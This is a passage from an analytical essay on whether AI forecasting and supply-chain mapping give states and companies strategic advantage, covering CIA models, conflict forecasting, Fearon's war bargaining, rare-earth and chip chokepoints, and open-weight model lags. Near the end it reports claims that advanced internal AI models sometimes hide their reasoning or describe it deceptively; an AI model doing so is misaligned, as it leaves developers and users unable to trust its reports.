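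The 90% figure also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If someone who always predicted no change would have been right 85% of the time, 90% is a modest improvement. Feder also wasn't a detached judge. By his account in Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, he had used the model well over a thousand times, and it was right whenever it disagreed with the experts. Science News lists among its successes a forecast that China would reclaim Hong Kong, made 12 years before it did, or around 1985. Britain had agreed to the handover in December 1984. A forecast about who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, made five years before he died, is much more impressive.

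The model seems to have helped experts turn what they knew into a definite forecast, but the CIA's 90% figure doesn't show that the model could work without them. The figure also doesn't cover the use that would matter most to a government. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) points out in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* that officials often want to know the consequences of different courses of action. An analyst can change one input, such as the finance ministry's influence, and run the model again, but that produces a causal forecast, and the CIA's figure is for ordinary forecasts.

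### Forecasting teams and simulated leaders

Some newer methods still rely mainly on people. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes one that the research organisation RAND developed with Metaculus. Experts write scenarios, then break each into the forces behind it and the early signs that it is happening. They turn the signs into precise questions and choose those whose answers would be most useful. A crowd of forecasters gives probabilities for the answers, and the experts revise the scenarios as the probabilities change.

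In a regime-collapse scenario, one sign might be soldiers refusing orders, and the question based on it might be whether a serving general will publicly defect by June. This makes a vague worry easier to track. But someone still has to choose the right signs, and accurate answers to ten small questions don't add up to an accurate forecast of the collapse. Another RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), presents forecasting as an addition to intelligence analysts' existing methods rather than a replacement.

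The CIA has a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* report. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* reports that the agency's technology chief praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had deployed it, but that praise is not evidence that the virtual leaders decide as the real ones would.

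Simulated leaders are probably less accurate than simulated voters. Park and colleagues' simulations drew on two-hour interviews with people who had no particular reason to lie. A foreign president won't give such an interview, and advisers write many of the speeches that a model could learn from. Mistakes about individual voters can also partly cancel out in a large sample, which can't happen when the prediction is about one president. A simulated president may still be useful for rehearsing a negotiation, or for reminding an analyst of an objection the real one has raised before.

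A simulation of a leader also becomes obsolete when that leader dies or leaves office. By 9 March 2026, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei was dead and his son Mojtaba had succeeded him as Iran's supreme leader. Anyone who had spent years modelling the father would have had to start again during a war, with a man who had said much less in public.

### Analysts in a data centre

AI may help a state more by finding out what is happening now than by imitating its opponents. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect models to combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents into one system that officials can query. They think military intelligence will be among the first areas where having the best AI gives a country a geopolitical advantage.

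Kruus and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary uplift study, which measures how much AI improves performance on a task. The questions they have in mind for AI systems, such as how many aircraft are at a base, already have correct answers. Success on these wouldn't show that a model could predict a decision a cabinet hasn't made yet, or infer the social secrets that interest Pruet and colleagues.

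Automated analysis could still change the balance of power between states. An agency with 50 specialists on a country can follow its ministers and generals, but not every colonel, mayor and factory. If software could follow them all, the agency might notice fuel moving towards a border long before any minister spoke of war. The CIA's deputy director has said that the agency has more than 300 AI projects and has produced its first AI-assisted intelligence report, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

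Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy suggest that others want similar coverage. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that they include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios couldn't verify the documents at the time, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Goldstein and Benson have since released an archive of the material through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says the company had also mapped Taiwan's government institutions, including their political leanings and attitudes to China, and that its active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific.

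However, having a profile of someone doesn't mean being able to predict their decisions. Party alone predicts most votes in Congress, so a Chinese official can usually guess how a senator will vote on tariffs without a secret file. The files would be more valuable for choosing whom to influence and what to say to them. As with voters, the value of the files would depend on whether the messages worked.

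### Few cases and false alarms

Many states would like to know whether another government is about to fall or go to war. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, the best-known public system for forecasting armed conflict. Every month it forecasts deaths in conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Since anyone can read these forecasts, they give no state an exclusive advantage.

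Recent violence is the best guide to future violence, so systems that forecast conflict do best where a war is already going on. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used the topics of millions of newspaper articles to look for warning signs in countries without recent fighting. The articles helped, but outbreaks in peaceful countries remained much harder to predict than renewed fighting elsewhere.

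When an event is rare, even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of countries have a coup in a given year, and a system flags 80% of those countries but also 10% of the others. In 1,000 country-years, it will flag 16 of the 20 with a coup and 98 of the 980 without one. Only 16 of its 114 warnings, or about one in seven, will be right.

That is still seven times the usual risk, which may justify updating an evacuation plan but not sending troops. If a second, independent alarm of the same quality went off, the chance of a coup would rise to 57%. Two models that read the same news aren't independent, so a state with spies in the barracks could gain more from their reports than from a second model.

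The base rate depends on which cases seem comparable. When the forecasting group Sentinel discussed whether Iran's regime would fall in 2025, its forecasters disagreed widely. One who was unsure relied on how often regimes in the region had changed, and estimated a 25% chance that Iran's would fall by the end of the year. To illustrate with invented figures, five regime changes in ten countries over 25 years would give a rate of 2% per country per year. But if four of those countries had come under foreign attack and two of their regimes had fallen, the rate among those four would be 50%. The second group is more like a country at war, but four cases are too few to learn much from.

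Closed societies make this worse, because censors remove the local reporting a model needs and officials may not tell even their own leader the truth. A rival can also mislead a model by repeating harmless actions before a real attack. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt repeatedly held military exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts came to see such movements as routine. One simple rule estimates the chance of an attack by dividing the number of past attacks plus one by the number of past exercises plus two. After 20 harmless exercises, it would put the chance that the next one was an attack at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Each further harmless exercise would lower the estimate, even if Egypt was preparing to attack.

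### Private information and war

Would better prediction make war less likely? In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to find it is that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight. Each also has a reason to exaggerate both, so its rival can't simply believe what it says.

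Suppose West and East dispute gas revenues worth 100. West has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the winner would take all the revenues. War would cost West 10. It would cost East 10 if its leaders are determined and 30 if they are reluctant, but only East knows which. A determined East expects 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting, so it will concede up to 70. A reluctant East expects 40 − 30 = 10, so it will concede up to 90.

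West can safely demand 70, or demand 90 and risk a war from which it expects 50. If the chance that East is reluctant is 40%, demanding 90 yields an average of 66, so West demands 70 and there is no war. If the chance is 60%, demanding 90 yields an average of 74, so West takes the risk, and there is a war 40% of the time.

Now give West a model that predicts whether East is reluctant. The table shows the resulting chance of war.

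| How often the model is right | War risk if West would otherwise be cautious | War risk if West would otherwise gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0% | 40% |
| 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect model prevents war whether West is reckless or cautious. An imperfect model also makes war less likely when West is reckless, but it makes war more likely when West is cautious, because West now trusts the model enough to demand 90 and is sometimes wrong. At 80% accuracy, the cautious West gains 4 on average and East loses 6.4, and the extra wars destroy the difference of 2.4. A state that intercepts its rival's negotiating instructions can gain in the same way with less risk of a mistake.

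This example assumes that West makes one demand and can't lower it. In real negotiations, West could reduce the demand after a refusal, which would prevent some of these wars. East would also respond to the model. Its reluctant leaders would try to look determined, for instance by moving troops to the border, and determined leaders might have to do something even riskier or more expensive to stand out.

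Prediction is more dangerous when a state can use it to learn how to win. Suppose West uses a model to find East's hidden missiles, raising West's chance of victory from 60% to 85%. West now expects 75 from war. East still believes West's chance of victory is 60%, so even if West knows East is determined, East won't concede more than 70. West could prove its new strength by revealing what it knows, but East would then move the missiles. A secret advantage like this can leave no settlement that both sides would accept, which gives the better informed side a reason to attack.

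Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain. If West expects East to be much stronger in ten years, it has little reason to trust East's promise not to use that strength, and may prefer to fight now. A more accurate forecast of East's rise doesn't solve this problem, and may alert West to it sooner.

According to a 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board, the KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power, based on about 40,000 weighted factors and with the United States set at 100. Its experts wanted a Soviet score of at least 60, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. Soviet leaders already worried that the United States might attack first, and the falling score could only have added to that worry. The episode shows how a model can make a fear seem precise even when its weights are largely guesses. It doesn't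 show that such models cause wars, since neither side attacked.

### Forecasts and the decision to fight

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that bettors on Polymarket that day gave the regime a 59% chance of surviving the operation and a 55% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027. By 8 June the figures were 99% and 13%. The regime was still in place in August, when the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) argued that its leaders would fight before giving in but that time was against them.

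US intelligence seems to have judged this better than the market did in February. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reported on 9 March that US intelligence had concluded regime change was unlikely in either a short or a long war. One war can't settle who forecasts better, and the bettors placed their bets on its first day.

The United States had that assessment, but by June, months after agreeing to a ceasefire, it had struggled to achieve its core objectives in the war, according to *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction* (Pascal, 2026). This doesn't prove that leaders ignored their analysts, because a government can have reasons to fight other than toppling a regime. But leaders often do ignore forecasts. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two US intelligence forecasting efforts, which found that the results were essentially ignored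 in the policy process.

RAND has since closed its own crowd forecasting programme, after 3,433 people had made about 200,000 forecasts. AI can replace much of that labour at little cost. A president may still not read the forecasts, although one who already trusts a chatbot might be more inclined to ask it for them.

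## Supply chains: whether mapping dependence gives power to coerce

A state that can't predict a rival's decisions may still be able to influence them by threatening to withhold something the rival needs. Supply chains also give a model far more evidence to learn from than cabinet meetings do, because they generate invoices, tax returns and shipping documents.

### Watching the traffic and cutting it off

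*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks give lasting power to states that control their busiest hubs. Such a state can watch what passes through a hub (the panopticon effect) or shut its rivals out (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this power as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network. For example, after Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, American penalties threatened foreign firms with no presence in the United States, largely because of the country's importance to the global financial network.

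To coerce others through a network, a state needs a central position in it, legal authority over the companies that run the hub, and institutions that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could both monitor international financial messages and exclude other countries from the system. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over data but had no domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman examine only these two networks in detail, and they call their evidence on supply chains anecdotal.

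Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held an older view of globalisation, expected such lopsided positions to weaken as other hubs developed. Farrell and Newman reply that large networks tend to produce a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. For physical goods, how long a lopsided position lasts depends largely on how long it takes to build another mine or factory.

A predictive model could reveal a chokepoint that few people know about, or forecast how long a target would need to work around a cut-off, but it can't give a state authority over a hub. The target could also use a similar model to find its own weak points first.

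### How supply networks are mapped

*Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world has more than 300 million firms and about 13 billion supply links. Nobody has yet mapped these links, and the paper calls for an international effort to do so.

The best existing maps each cover a single country and use value added tax records. The tax authority can work out the value of a sale between two firms by dividing the tax by the tax rate. The United States is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without such a tax, so its government lacks this data. Customs records show goods crossing a border but not what happens to them afterwards, and bank payments show who paid whom but often not what they bought.

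Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used Hungarian tax records to simulate the failure of each of 91,595 firms in turn. They found 32 firms that could each affect about 23% of the country's production if they failed and nobody replaced them. For 99.8% of firms, the effect would be less than 1%. The 32 firms have almost the same effect because about two thirds of them depend on one another so heavily that if one fails, the others follow, and the remaining third supply that group.

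A rival couldn't identify these firms by size, because some are thousands of times larger than others. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) found a similar problem in a simulation of the US economy. When firms couldn't replace their inputs, sales figures were a poor guide to how critical each firm was, and the largest error was 87% of the highest true score. A rival who studied only company accounts could therefore miss a very effective target.

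However, the result for Hungary depends on assumptions about which inputs firms need. Diem and colleagues treated every type of physical input as essential to producers of physical goods. If all firms needed every input, including services such as consulting, 66 firms could each affect about 42% of production, but if no input was essential, no group of extremely risky firms appeared.

Tax records can also miss small purchases. In 2017 Hungarian firms had to report only transactions with more than 1 million forints (about $3,500) of tax, according to *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025). At the standard tax rate, that excludes sales worth less than about $13,000, which could include the sale of a cheap part that a factory can't run without.

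### Guessing the missing links

Hungary's central bank has the tax data, but the researchers saw it without the firms' names. A foreign government would have to steal such records or infer the links between firms from other information.

One approach is to build an artificial network with the same overall statistics as a real one. Ng, Mungo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic supply networks*, did this for 100,000 Hungarian firms using only public information. Their network closely matches real ones in how many customers and suppliers firms typically have. But less than 1% of its links run in both directions, compared with 3 to 5% in real networks, and its firms form fewer tight clusters. Economists could use it to simulate how a shock spreads, but because its firms are invented, a government couldn't use it to choose which real company to cut off.

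Language models can instead extract real links between firms from text. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) searched 170 million archived webpages from semiconductor firms using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the model classified a page as describing a business relationship, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 70% of the pages that described one. The resulting map links more than 1,300 firms.

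Köse and colleagues compared their web map with a commercial database from S&P. Among firms that appear in both, the web map has 1,692 supply links and S&P has 3,031, with 380 in common. This overlap can be used to estimate the total number of links, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The web map found about 13% of S&P's links. If it also found 13% of all links among these firms, there are about 13,500, and the two sources together contain about a third of them. The true total would be lower if many of the web links are wrong, and higher if both sources tend to find the same well-known relationships.

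A frontier model could probably read the pages more accurately, but it couldn't find a supplier that no page mentions. Firms like to advertise famous customers but have little reason to announce that they would have to close without one small supplier. A link between two firms also doesn't show how much one buys from the other or how easily it could buy elsewhere. Köse and colleagues warn that statistical methods for inferring links can't reliably measure how much a particular firm depends on another.

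### A part worth 1% of costs

Suppose a part accounts for 1% of a factory's costs, but the factory can't make anything without it. In the kind of model that Diem and colleagues use, the factory's output is

share of normal output = the smallest value of (amount available ÷ amount needed) among its essential inputs

If a factory's only supplier of an essential part stops selling and nothing replaces the part, output falls to zero, however much steel and labour the factory has. If other suppliers can immediately provide 30% of the parts it needs, output falls by 70% at first, then recovers as they expand production.

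| Month after the cut-off | Need met by other suppliers | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

Altogether, the factory loses 1.6 months of output, while the supplier gives up sales worth only 1% of the factory's costs. But the factory could fill every gap in the table by keeping a stock of 1.6 months' worth of parts, which would cost only 1.6% of one month's spending.

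The threat therefore works best when the supplier knows about the dependence and the factory doesn't. If both have the same map, the factory can stock up on parts that are cheap and easy to store, leaving only the chokepoints that take years to replace. Firms may still not protect themselves enough, because a firm like one of the 32 in Hungary would pay for its own stocks while much of the benefit went to the rest of the economy.

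A government also can't fill in the table's middle column from a map of current purchases. It needs a causal forecast of how suppliers, customers and smugglers would respond to a cut-off, and the factory may know its own stocks and alternatives much better than any outsider.

### Rare earths and chips

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including two used in powerful magnets for electric cars and missiles. The following month Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets. In October China announced controls on more elements and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

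China soon suspended the October controls for a year, as part of a deal in which the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export rule of its own. On 9 November 2026, while the two countries were negotiating a broader trade deal, China extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China still requires licences to export the first seven elements. It has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the ban still applies to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

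China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. This had been public knowledge for years, so China didn't need AI to find the chokepoint. It won concessions because it had legal authority over the refineries and other countries couldn't build replacements quickly. Information may have helped it decide which exports to delay. Export licensing could also give China more of this information, since officials can ask who will use each shipment and for what.

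The United States had a similar advantage in advanced chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them, partly to slow China's AI development. Few companies could make either, and they were well known in the industry. Some of the most important machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States also had to persuade those governments to impose controls.

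American officials knew where the chokepoint was, but not exactly how to use it. The first rule limited chips by their computing performance and by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections, and the United States had to tighten the rule a year later. Chip firms have also changed their trading partners. In Köse and colleagues' map, links between American and Chinese firms fell sharply in 2020, and new ones have since become much rarer. As those firms separate, each country has less power to coerce the other by threatening to cut the remaining links.

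A less obvious dependence became clear in autumn 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from the Chinese plant where Nexperia finished most of its chips. The chips cost very little, but carmakers warned that production lines would stop, and Honda cut output in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. With a good supply map, the government could have known about the dependence on the Chinese plant beforehand, though it might have acted anyway.

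Governments are building such maps, at least for defensive purposes. One of Diem's co-authors worked at Hungary's central bank, and in 2024 the US Department of Commerce introduced SCALE, a tool for assessing supply-chain risks across American industries. A government that used AI mapping to choose targets for coercion would have good reason to keep this secret, because targets that found out could start stockpiling.

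### The grain deal of 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union got the better of a grain deal with the United States because only the Soviet buyers knew how much they were going to buy. The United States should have had the stronger bargaining position, since it had plenty of grain and the Soviet Union badly needed some.

Severe cold and thin snow had destroyed about a third of the Soviet winter grain, and Soviet leaders had promised people more meat, which required more animal feed. On 29 June buyers from Exportkhleb, the Soviet grain agency, began calling large grain companies from a Washington hotel. They met the companies separately and in secret, according to Fialka, a reporter for the *Washington Star*. When executives from one of them, Cargill, mentioned wheat, the buyers changed the subject to corn.

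In July and August, six companies sold the Soviet Union 428 million bushels of wheat for about $700 million. GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, an investigation by Congress's auditors, lists each company's sales. Continental sold the most, 197 million bushels, so even the best-informed company had made less than half of the sales. Luttrell (1973), in *The Russian Wheat Deal*, calculated that the Soviet purchases equalled 30% of an average American wheat harvest.

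The US government helped pay for the Soviet purchases. It offered the Soviet Union $750 million of credit over three years, and it paid exporters the difference between the American price of wheat and a lower target price for exports. The subsidies rose as American prices rose. The government had budgeted $67 million for them and paid $316 million, though a little over half of the subsidised wheat went to other countries.

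Most of the Soviet wheat cost about $1.61 a bushel. By the following May the American price was $2.71, and the same purchases would have cost about $470 million more. The price reached $4.45 in August 1973. The Soviet buyers probably didn't foresee most of this rise, which Luttrell also attributes to poor harvests elsewhere, a shortage of Peruvian fish meal for animal feed, and currency changes that made American crops cheaper for foreigners. Traders didn't foresee it either, since in mid-August 1972 they were buying wheat for delivery the next May at only $1.85.

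American officials had been warned. David (2024), drawing on declassified files, found that from January 1972 CIA publications had forecast a poor Soviet harvest and higher imports. Marshall (1973), in *Soviet Grain, an Intelligence Failure?*, told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the main failure was in communication. The CIA's key analysts had estimated Soviet needs fairly accurately, but the agency's reports didn't sound urgent and the analysts had no contact on Kissinger's staff. Senior officials at the Department of Agriculture had turned down some CIA reports. After years of surpluses, the department also saw a large export order as an opportunity.

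Fialka accused the department of suppressing two reports on the Soviet harvest. The CIA replied that an unclassified report of 26 June had already described the lost winter grain and suggested that the Soviet Union might buy more wheat. Anyone who read it could have guessed that large orders were possible, but not that six companies were filling them at once. According to GAO, the companies' reports to a commodity regulator could have alerted the subsidy officials, but those officials weren't receiving them.

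The exporters don't seem to have gained from inside knowledge of the Soviet plans. The five that gave GAO access to their records reported results ranging from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents on their main wheat sales to the Soviet Union. GAO noted that they hadn't built up unusually large stocks beforehand.

The CIA's analysts already had a good forecast of the harvest, so a better model would have added little. But Washington had no running total of the companies' sales. LegiStorm's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) records that exporters have had to report their sales every week since September 1973, but that the figures were often unreliable.

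### Watching the Soviet harvest from space

The CIA also improved its forecasts. It built a computer model called UPSTREET that could update its estimate of the Soviet harvest every ten days as new weather data arrived, and from about 1974 it regularly used images from the civilian Landsat satellites. In tests, the model's error was between 2 and 8%. Because imports make up the difference between what a country grows and what it needs, a small percentage error in the harvest estimate can cause a much larger one in the estimate of imports. An 8% error on a harvest of 200 million tons is 16 million tons, not far short of the 19 million tons of grain and soybeans that American companies sold to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1972.

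A separate satellite programme run by three other US agencies had mixed results. Its estimate of the Soviet wheat harvest was close to the actual figure partly because errors in its estimates of planted area and yield cancelled out, according to GAO's *Crop Forecasting by Satellite* (1978).

In 1977 the Soviet Union surprised Washington again. American officials had expected a Soviet harvest of 215 million tons, but it came to 194 million. By the time the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced this, his buyers had secretly ordered 18 to 20 million tons of grain from several countries. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* explains that a 1975 agreement required the Soviets to tell Washington if they bought more than 8 million tons of American grain. The buyers avoided this by ordering through European companies and the European subsidiaries of American ones. The Soviets had also shown visiting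 American inspectors unusually healthy fields.

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter tried to exploit Soviet dependence on imported grain by blocking all sales beyond the 8 million tons a year that a US-Soviet agreement allowed. The Soviet Union bought more from Argentina and other countries instead, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. The CIA estimated the 1981 Soviet harvest at 158 million tons, and the official figure, released five years later, was 158.2 million. The United States could by then forecast how much grain the Soviet Union would lack, but it couldn't stop other countries from supplying that grain.

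## How long a lead in prediction would last

The CIA needed satellites and its own computer model to forecast the Soviet harvest. By July 2026, anyone with $8 could buy an AI forecast on almost any subject. To stay ahead, a state or company now needs something its rivals can't quickly get. That could be a better model, better forecasting software built around a model, private data, or enough computing power to ask a model millions of questions.

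### The model and the program around it

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best proprietary ones on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

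Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag for open models of about four months, which resets with each round of releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity.

The gap between open models and the frontier doesn't seem to be closing. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on one index to the date when the gap would disappear. On that date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had already doubted the trend line because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the period it was made in.

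These figures don't measure forecasting, where the program around the model can matter more. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a good program improved forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, though several people in the field thought this too low. By November, Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind specialised forecasters. Someone who built a good program around Kimi might forecast better than someone who asked the best chatbot. But an AI developer can build such a program too, and a model that plans its own research well needs less guidance from one.

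Forecasters can also train a model specifically to forecast. Earlier tournament winners mostly used ready-made models without such training, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The startup Mantic has since trained a model called Inkling 2 Small to do the research and the forecasting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the model was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The test had only 200 questions, all with numerical answers, and ran Fable at medium effort. Still, the result suggests that a company can compete with the best forecasters without a frontier model of its own.

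Mantic needed other companies' frontier models to train its own. A single outcome is a poor guide to a forecast's quality, and in one of Mantic's simulations an overconfident forecast outscored the ideal one 60% of the time. Mantic therefore scored its model against forecasts from a group of frontier models as well as against actual outcomes. If developers stopped releasing their best models, companies trying to catch up would lose this source of feedback for training.

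### Private data and computing power

Good training questions are scarce. About 848,000 numerical questions settled on three large platforms in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, trivial questions, and questions about sport, weather and cryptocurrency prices. Mantic used language models to write 45,000 more from the news. It also built its own store of past news, statistics and old versions of Wikipedia, because fetching the material from outside services at their usual rate limits would have taken about nine years. A rival company could overcome these obstacles with money and time, though a hobbyist might not.

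A rival can't get exclusive data just by waiting. A tax authority sees sales between firms, and a card company sees what people bought this morning. A company that sold AI forecasts could also see its customers' questions, and might learn a lot if several banks asked about the same borrower on the same day. Exclusive data may therefore give the longest-lasting lead, but only on a narrow subject. Card records that help predict retail sales could be useless for predicting a coup.

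Computing power lets a forecaster ask far more questions. Mantic forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of 500 large American companies under 50 scenarios, once assuming each scenario happened and once assuming it didn't. That makes 500 × 2 × 50 × 2 = 100,000 forecasts, which would cost $800,000 at $8 each, or about $53,000 at a fifteenth of that price. Most governments and large companies could afford either sum, but they might have more trouble acting on so many forecasts, or telling a surprising insight from a mistake.

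Training new frontier models takes much more computing power. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75%, and China's at 15%. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could widen that gap. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries.

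Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly the performance of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which came out in 2022. Data centres that were already supplying more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally drops an earlier plan to control exports of some models' weights.

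It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese models. The rule will probably delay new models more than it limits forecasting with existing ones, which takes far fewer chips. If no better open-weight model appeared before June 2027, the lag would reach about nine months.

### What a few months are worth

If both sides keep improving at the same speed, a follower who is three months behind stays three months behind, and the leader's edge is the amount forecasters improve in that time. The lead can therefore last longer than three months. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month, on the scale where professionals score about 35.

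The table converts this into probabilities. In Alexander's estimates of how good AI could get, 29 more points on that scale raised the average probability by 8 percentage points. The table is only a rough guide because it scales this increase down proportionally for smaller gains, which may not be accurate.

| Lag | Points behind | Leader's average probability for the actual outcome, where the follower says 50% | How often the leader picks the right side |
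|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 | 50.7% | 56% |
| 6 months | 5.4 | 51.5% | 59% |
| 9 months | 8.1 | 52.2% | 61% |

A trader who could bet thousands of times against the follower would profit greatly from even the smallest of these edges. But a government with the same edge in a single crisis would often do no better than its rival. The edge would also shrink if AI neared a limit on accuracy, because three months of progress would then add very little.

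### Models that stay inside the company

Raschka compares only models that the public can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

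If a developer used a model for six months before releasing it, anyone relying on the best open-weight model would be about nine months behind that developer instead of three. If the developer never released it, outsiders could no longer work out the gap from public scores.

The gap could also keep growing. Segal argues that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union might never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and development still takes enormous amounts of money, energy and computing power. A developer could use an internal-only model to build the next one while its rivals worked with older models.

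If AI systems could improve themselves, their forecasting might improve more slowly than their other skills. A model can practise mathematics as fast as its computers allow, but nobody can check a forecast about next year's election until next year. A self-improving system could study old events more thoroughly and write better forecasting programs, but its owner would have to wait as long as anyone else for new outcomes.

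Developers use their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't show that executives ask such models how rivals, regulators or customers will behave. The reviewer of *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suspects that they do, but had little inside information.

Executives who did ask would have reason to be wary of the answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or describe it deceptively. A developer can check a model's record on thousands of short-term questions but may still be unable to tell whether the model is being honest about a single secret negotiation.

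### When a short lead is enough

Suppose two companies compete every week for a contract worth $1 million, and once for a mine worth $1 billion. Better forecasts raise one company's chance of winning each contest from 50% to 60% until its rival catches up after 13 weeks. That lead is worth $1.3 million in contracts on average. If the mine is sold during those 13 weeks, the lead is worth another $100 million on average.

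However, if the sale is equally likely to happen in any week over four years, the chance that it comes while the leader is ahead is only one in 16, and the expected gain from the mine falls to about $6 million. A short lead is therefore worth most to someone who can choose when to use it. A party usually can't move an election to the month when its model is best, but a company can choose when to launch a takeover bid, and a government can choose when to attack.

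The benefits of a single win can also last much longer than the lead in prediction that produced it. A party that narrowly wins a state legislature may get to draw the districts for the next decade. By contrast, a trader whose rivals catch up keeps the money already made but has to find a new edge to make more. Relying on a single contest is risky, though, because even a party with a 60% chance of winning has a 40% chance of losing.

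### Remedies and the links they act on

A government could limit exclusive data by forbidding AI and cloud companies from using one customer's questions or files to make forecasts for another. It could also make some private information public, as the United States did when it began requiring weekly reports of grain exports. But publishing Hungary's tax records could show a hostile state which 32 firms to attack. Limits on companies' use of data avoid that danger but don't cover data that a foreign government collects itself.

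A public forecasting service could produce 1,000 forecasts a day for $2.9 million a year, at $8 each. Publishing them would reduce the advantage of a better model in markets, but not the advantage of private data. If the service ran on a private developer's model, it would still depend on the kind of company whose control of forecasting worries Harford. Harford adds that much of a forecast's value can come from the work of making it, which officials would miss if they only read the published number.

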